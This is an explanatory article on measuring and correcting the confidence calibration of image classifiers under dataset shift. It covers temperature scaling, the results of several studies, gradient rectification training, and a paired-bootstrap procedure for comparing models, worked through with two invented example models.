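The new order is less certain than the old one because the gap between the models shrank from 0.056 to 0.005, and each figure has a random error of nearly 0.002 with a test set of 45,000 images. It is safer to conclude that ConvNeXt's disadvantage disappeared. Temperature scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration error. This could happen if Swin was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, which would require opposite corrections, but Hekler and colleagues don't establish the cause.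 More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, did better than temperature scaling for every model on these ordinary photographs.

Recalibration could increase calibration error on damaged photographs. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, at the two worst levels of damage in ImageNet-C, by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. The more flexible methods also made EVA's calibration worse. On ImageNet-A, recalibration raised ConvNeXt's ECE. ResNet and ViT improved, but less than on ImageNet-V2.

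The direction of the original error explains this pattern. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the fitted temperature raised their confidence, on shifted images too. The hypothetical underconfident model in the earlier table had 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on ordinary images, but 42% confidence and 36% accuracy under a severe shift. Adding nine points of confidence would calibrate it on ordinary images. If scaling also added nine points under the severe shift, its error there would rise from 0.06 to 0.15. Scaling lowers an overconfident model's confidence, which helps on both kinds of image.

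EVA's ECE on damaged photographs rose because scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the overconfidence caused by the damage, not because EVA got worse at recognising them. Hekler and colleagues report that the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, even under severe shift, so the newer models' advantage doesn't come only from two errors cancelling. But they show this l1 result only in charts, and the l2 figures in their appendix cover only raw models on ordinary photographs.

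### What held up across 420 models

If a temperature fitted on ordinary images is often too low for hard ones, one remedy is to fit it on a slightly different mixture of images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this and many other ideas in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including classifying animals in camera-trap photographs, breast density in mammograms and everyday objects in drawings. Most of the shifts were ones that occur in real use, such as a new hospital, scanner or location. They measured the ECE and the full Brier score but did not test ImageNet-A.

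For single models, the remedy that worked best was adding pictures unrelated to the task to the recalibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images, and split each texture's label equally among all the classes. Adding the textures improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method tested. Plain temperature scaling with added textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for such shifts.

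The three-class network with a confidence of 79% shows why this works. Suppose it gives the same logits to the textures as to the ordinary images. With ten textures for every 100 ordinary images, the best confidence falls from 0.60 to (0.60 + 0.1/3) / 1.1 = 0.576, and the temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.00. The textures lower the network's confidence on every image, including the ordinary ones, where 0.60 was exactly right. Roschewitz and colleagues found this drawback in practice on several tasks, where the methods that did best under shift had a higher ECE on ordinary images.

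Their results also bear on the dispute about raw rankings, because the training method that was clearly best before recalibration lost most of its advantage once all the models were recalibrated in the same way. Before recalibration, models trained with both label smoothing, which softens the labels, and a penalty on very confident predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

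Two other differences remained after recalibration. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models, such as CLIP, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method was used. Averaging the outputs of three models also improved calibration. These averages were best calibrated when each model was scaled separately before averaging and the textures, which often made calibration worse, were left out.

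### Training for shifts without seeing them

Another approach is to train the network so that its confidence needs less correction under shift. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this without any images from the shifted set. Its method, FGR, changes the network's weights, so it is slower to apply than temperature scaling, although the paper also gives a shorter version for fine-tuning existing models.

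FGR removes fine detail from some of the training images, much as heavy JPEG compression does. Noise and blur mostly alter fine detail, so a network that relies on it can become confidently wrong on noisy or blurry images. But training on filtered images makes the network underconfident on ordinary ones, so FGR tracks a second loss, a smoothed version of the binned l2 calibration error on the unfiltered training images.

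Each training step moves the weights against a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Write g for the gradient of the main loss and h for the gradient of the calibration loss. If g · h is negative, a step that lowers the main loss raises the calibration loss. FGR then replaces g with

g − (g · h / |h|²) h,

which removes the conflicting part. For example, if g is (3, 1) and h is (−1, 1), then g · h is −2 and |h|² is 2, so the new gradient is (2, 2). Its product with h is zero, and a small step along it leaves the calibration loss almost unchanged.

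The next table gives the ECE of one type of network, DenseNet-121, trained in four ways. Zhang and colleagues define the ECE with equal-width bins and average it over 15 kinds of damage at five levels. In each cell, the first figure is for the raw model and the second is for the same model after temperature scaling:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.5%, 17.2% | 41.2%, 13.3% | 25.8%, 36.2% |
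| Label smoothing | 16.4%, 18.4% | 19.5%, 16.2% | 16.1%, 16.1% |
| Mixup | 14.8%, 17.8% | 12.4%, 16.3% | 11.8%, 16.8% |
| FGR | 9.0%, 9.9% | 8.5%, 7.6% | 12.4%, 11.2% |

FGR has the lowest ECE of these four in every column except raw models on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where Mixup is slightly better. It keeps its advantage after temperature scaling. However, another method, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, has a lower ECE than FGR on CIFAR-10-C after scaling (8.5% against 9.9%) and is more accurate there (82.5% against 75.1%).

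The other rows show how misleading a ranking made before scaling can be. On both CIFAR sets, label smoothing and Mixup look much better calibrated than standard training before scaling and slightly worse after it. But on Tiny-ImageNet-C, scaling makes the standard network's calibration worse by more than ten points, so always comparing models after recalibration would be just as risky as ignoring recalibration.

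FGR's results on real shifts are good but less consistent. On Camelyon17, which tests a tissue classifier on slides from a different hospital, standard training gave an ECE of 12.2%. The FGR paper reports an ECE of 2.36% with FGR in its main text and 1.14% in a later table. Either figure is a large improvement, but the discrepancy between them makes small differences between FGR and its closest competitors hard to interpret.

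### A procedure for comparing two models

A fair comparison has to keep the measurement the same for both models and show how much of the difference one number can remove. The following procedure does both, for a pair of models tested on ordinary photographs and on a hard set such as ImageNet-A:

1. Run both models on the same photographs, with the same list of classes and the same softmax. For ImageNet-A, this means using its 200 classes throughout, including when fitting the temperature. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from the images or from the probability that the other 800 classes take up.
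2. Split the ordinary photographs in two, and use one part for fitting the temperatures and the other for measuring. A temperature fitted on the measurement images would adapt to their chance patterns and make the error look too small. Keep the temperature from ordinary photographs when testing on the hard ones, because a user can't know in advance which hard photographs will come.
3. Use the l2 version for both models, since l1 and l2 figures aren't comparable, with the same number of equal-count bins. Repeat the measurement with finer bins, which matter most after scaling, when the remaining errors are small and the ranking is most sensitive to the bins.
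4. Use the debiased estimate, because the noise depends on accuracy and so differs between the models.
5. Put an interval around the difference between the models with a paired bootstrap, described below. Two separate intervals don't show how uncertain the difference is.
6. Report the average confidence minus the accuracy for each model. Two models with the same error may need opposite corrections, and the sign helps to predict whether a temperature from ordinary images will help or hurt on hard ones.
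7. Report the accuracy and the full Brier score as well, because calibration error alone can reward a model for giving every image the same confidence.
8. Give all the results before and after recalibration, and use the same fitting method for both models.

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of images. For a test set of 8,000 photographs, each round draws 8,000 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two models' squared l2 errors on this new sample. This is repeated for 1,000 rounds. Each round must use both models' outputs for the same drawn photographs, which makes the bootstrap paired. Squared errors are better than their roots here because a debiased estimate of the squared error can be negative, in which case it has no real square root.

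Pairing matters because models tend to misclassify the same photographs. If both models are overconfident, a sample with more of these photographs raises both errors, and the difference changes little. If one is overconfident and the other underconfident, the same sample raises the first error and lowers the second, so the difference varies more than separate intervals would suggest. A paired interval for the difference has the right width in both cases.

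Each bootstrap sample keeps the chance gaps of the original sample, so the debiased estimates from these samples are too high and on average equal the original plug-in value. A safer interval is the original debiased difference plus or minus two bootstrap standard deviations. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the temperatures. Resampling the fitting images as well, and refitting both temperatures each time, would include it.

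### Two invented models

Suppose two models classify photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. There are 2,000 ordinary photographs for fitting and 8,000 for measuring, as well as the 7,500 hard ones. To keep the arithmetic short, each model gives only two confidence levels on each set and divides its probability between two classes, one of which is always right:

| Photographs | Model A: confidence, share right | Model B: confidence, share right |
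|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first half | 0.75, 89% | 0.90, 85% |
| Ordinary, second half | 0.67, 81% | 0.70, 75% |
| Hard, first half | 0.67, 50% | 0.90, 35% |
| Hard, second half | 0.55, 30% | 0.60, 25% |

With two classes, temperature scaling raises the odds, c / (1 − c), to the power 1/T. Log loss on ordinary photographs is lowest at T = 0.51 for model A and T = 1.12 for model B. At these temperatures, A's confidences on those photographs rise from 0.75 to 0.90 and from 0.67 to 0.80, while B's fall from 0.90 to 0.88 and from 0.70 to 0.68.

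The next table gives the results that the procedure would produce on average, with the raw figure first and the scaled figure second:

| Model and photographs | Accuracy | l2 calibration error | Confidence minus accuracy | Full Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 85% | 0.142, 0.010 | −0.142, −0.002 | 0.292, 0.252 |
| B, ordinary | 80% | 0.050, 0.053 | 0.000, −0.021 | 0.320, 0.321 |
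| A, hard | 40% | 0.212, 0.298 | +0.208, +0.298 | 0.55, 0.64 |
| B, hard | 30% | 0.461, 0.443 | +0.450, +0.433 | 0.84, 0.81 |

On ordinary photographs, B has the lower calibration error before scaling, but A has the lower error after it. A was underconfident at both levels, so a single temperature could correct nearly all of its error. B was overconfident at 0.90 and underconfident at 0.70, and no single temperature can fix both. Scaling slightly raises B's l2 error because the log loss gives more weight to the overconfidence at 0.90 than to the underconfidence at 0.70.

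The difference in squared error, A minus B, is +0.018 before scaling and −0.0027 after it. With 8,000 photographs, its standard error is at most about 0.0016 before scaling and 0.0006 after, however much the two models' mistakes overlap. Both differences are too large to be explained by sampling error. The estimated l2 errors after scaling still depend on the choice of estimator. With the plug-in estimator and 80 bins of 100 photographs, A's would be about 0.037 instead of 0.010 and B's about 0.066 instead of 0.053, which would shrink A's lead by about a third.

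On hard photographs, A has the lower error both before and after scaling, although scaling raises A's error and slightly lowers B's. The signed differences show that A starts out underconfident on ordinary photographs, which limits its overconfidence on hard ones. Scaling removes this underconfidence, so A's error on hard photographs rises. A has the lower full Brier score in every comparison, even on ordinary photographs before scaling, where its calibration error is nearly three times B's.

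Which model is better for a user depends on whether they have labelled images for recalibration. Suppose that asking a person costs 1 and a wrong label costs 6, so the cost rule accepts labels with confidence above 0.83. On ordinary photographs, raw A's confidence never reaches this threshold, so every photograph goes to a person at a cost of 1. The rule accepts half of raw B's labels, for an average cost of 0.95, so B is slightly better for someone without labelled images. After scaling, the rule also accepts half of A's labels, and A's average cost falls to 0.83 while B's stays at 0.95.

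On hard photographs, A costs less than B with or without scaling. A's confidence never exceeds 0.80 on these photographs, so every one still goes to a person at a cost of 1. The rule accepts half of B's labels, and because 65% of the accepted labels are wrong, B costs an average of 2.45 per photograph before and after scaling.
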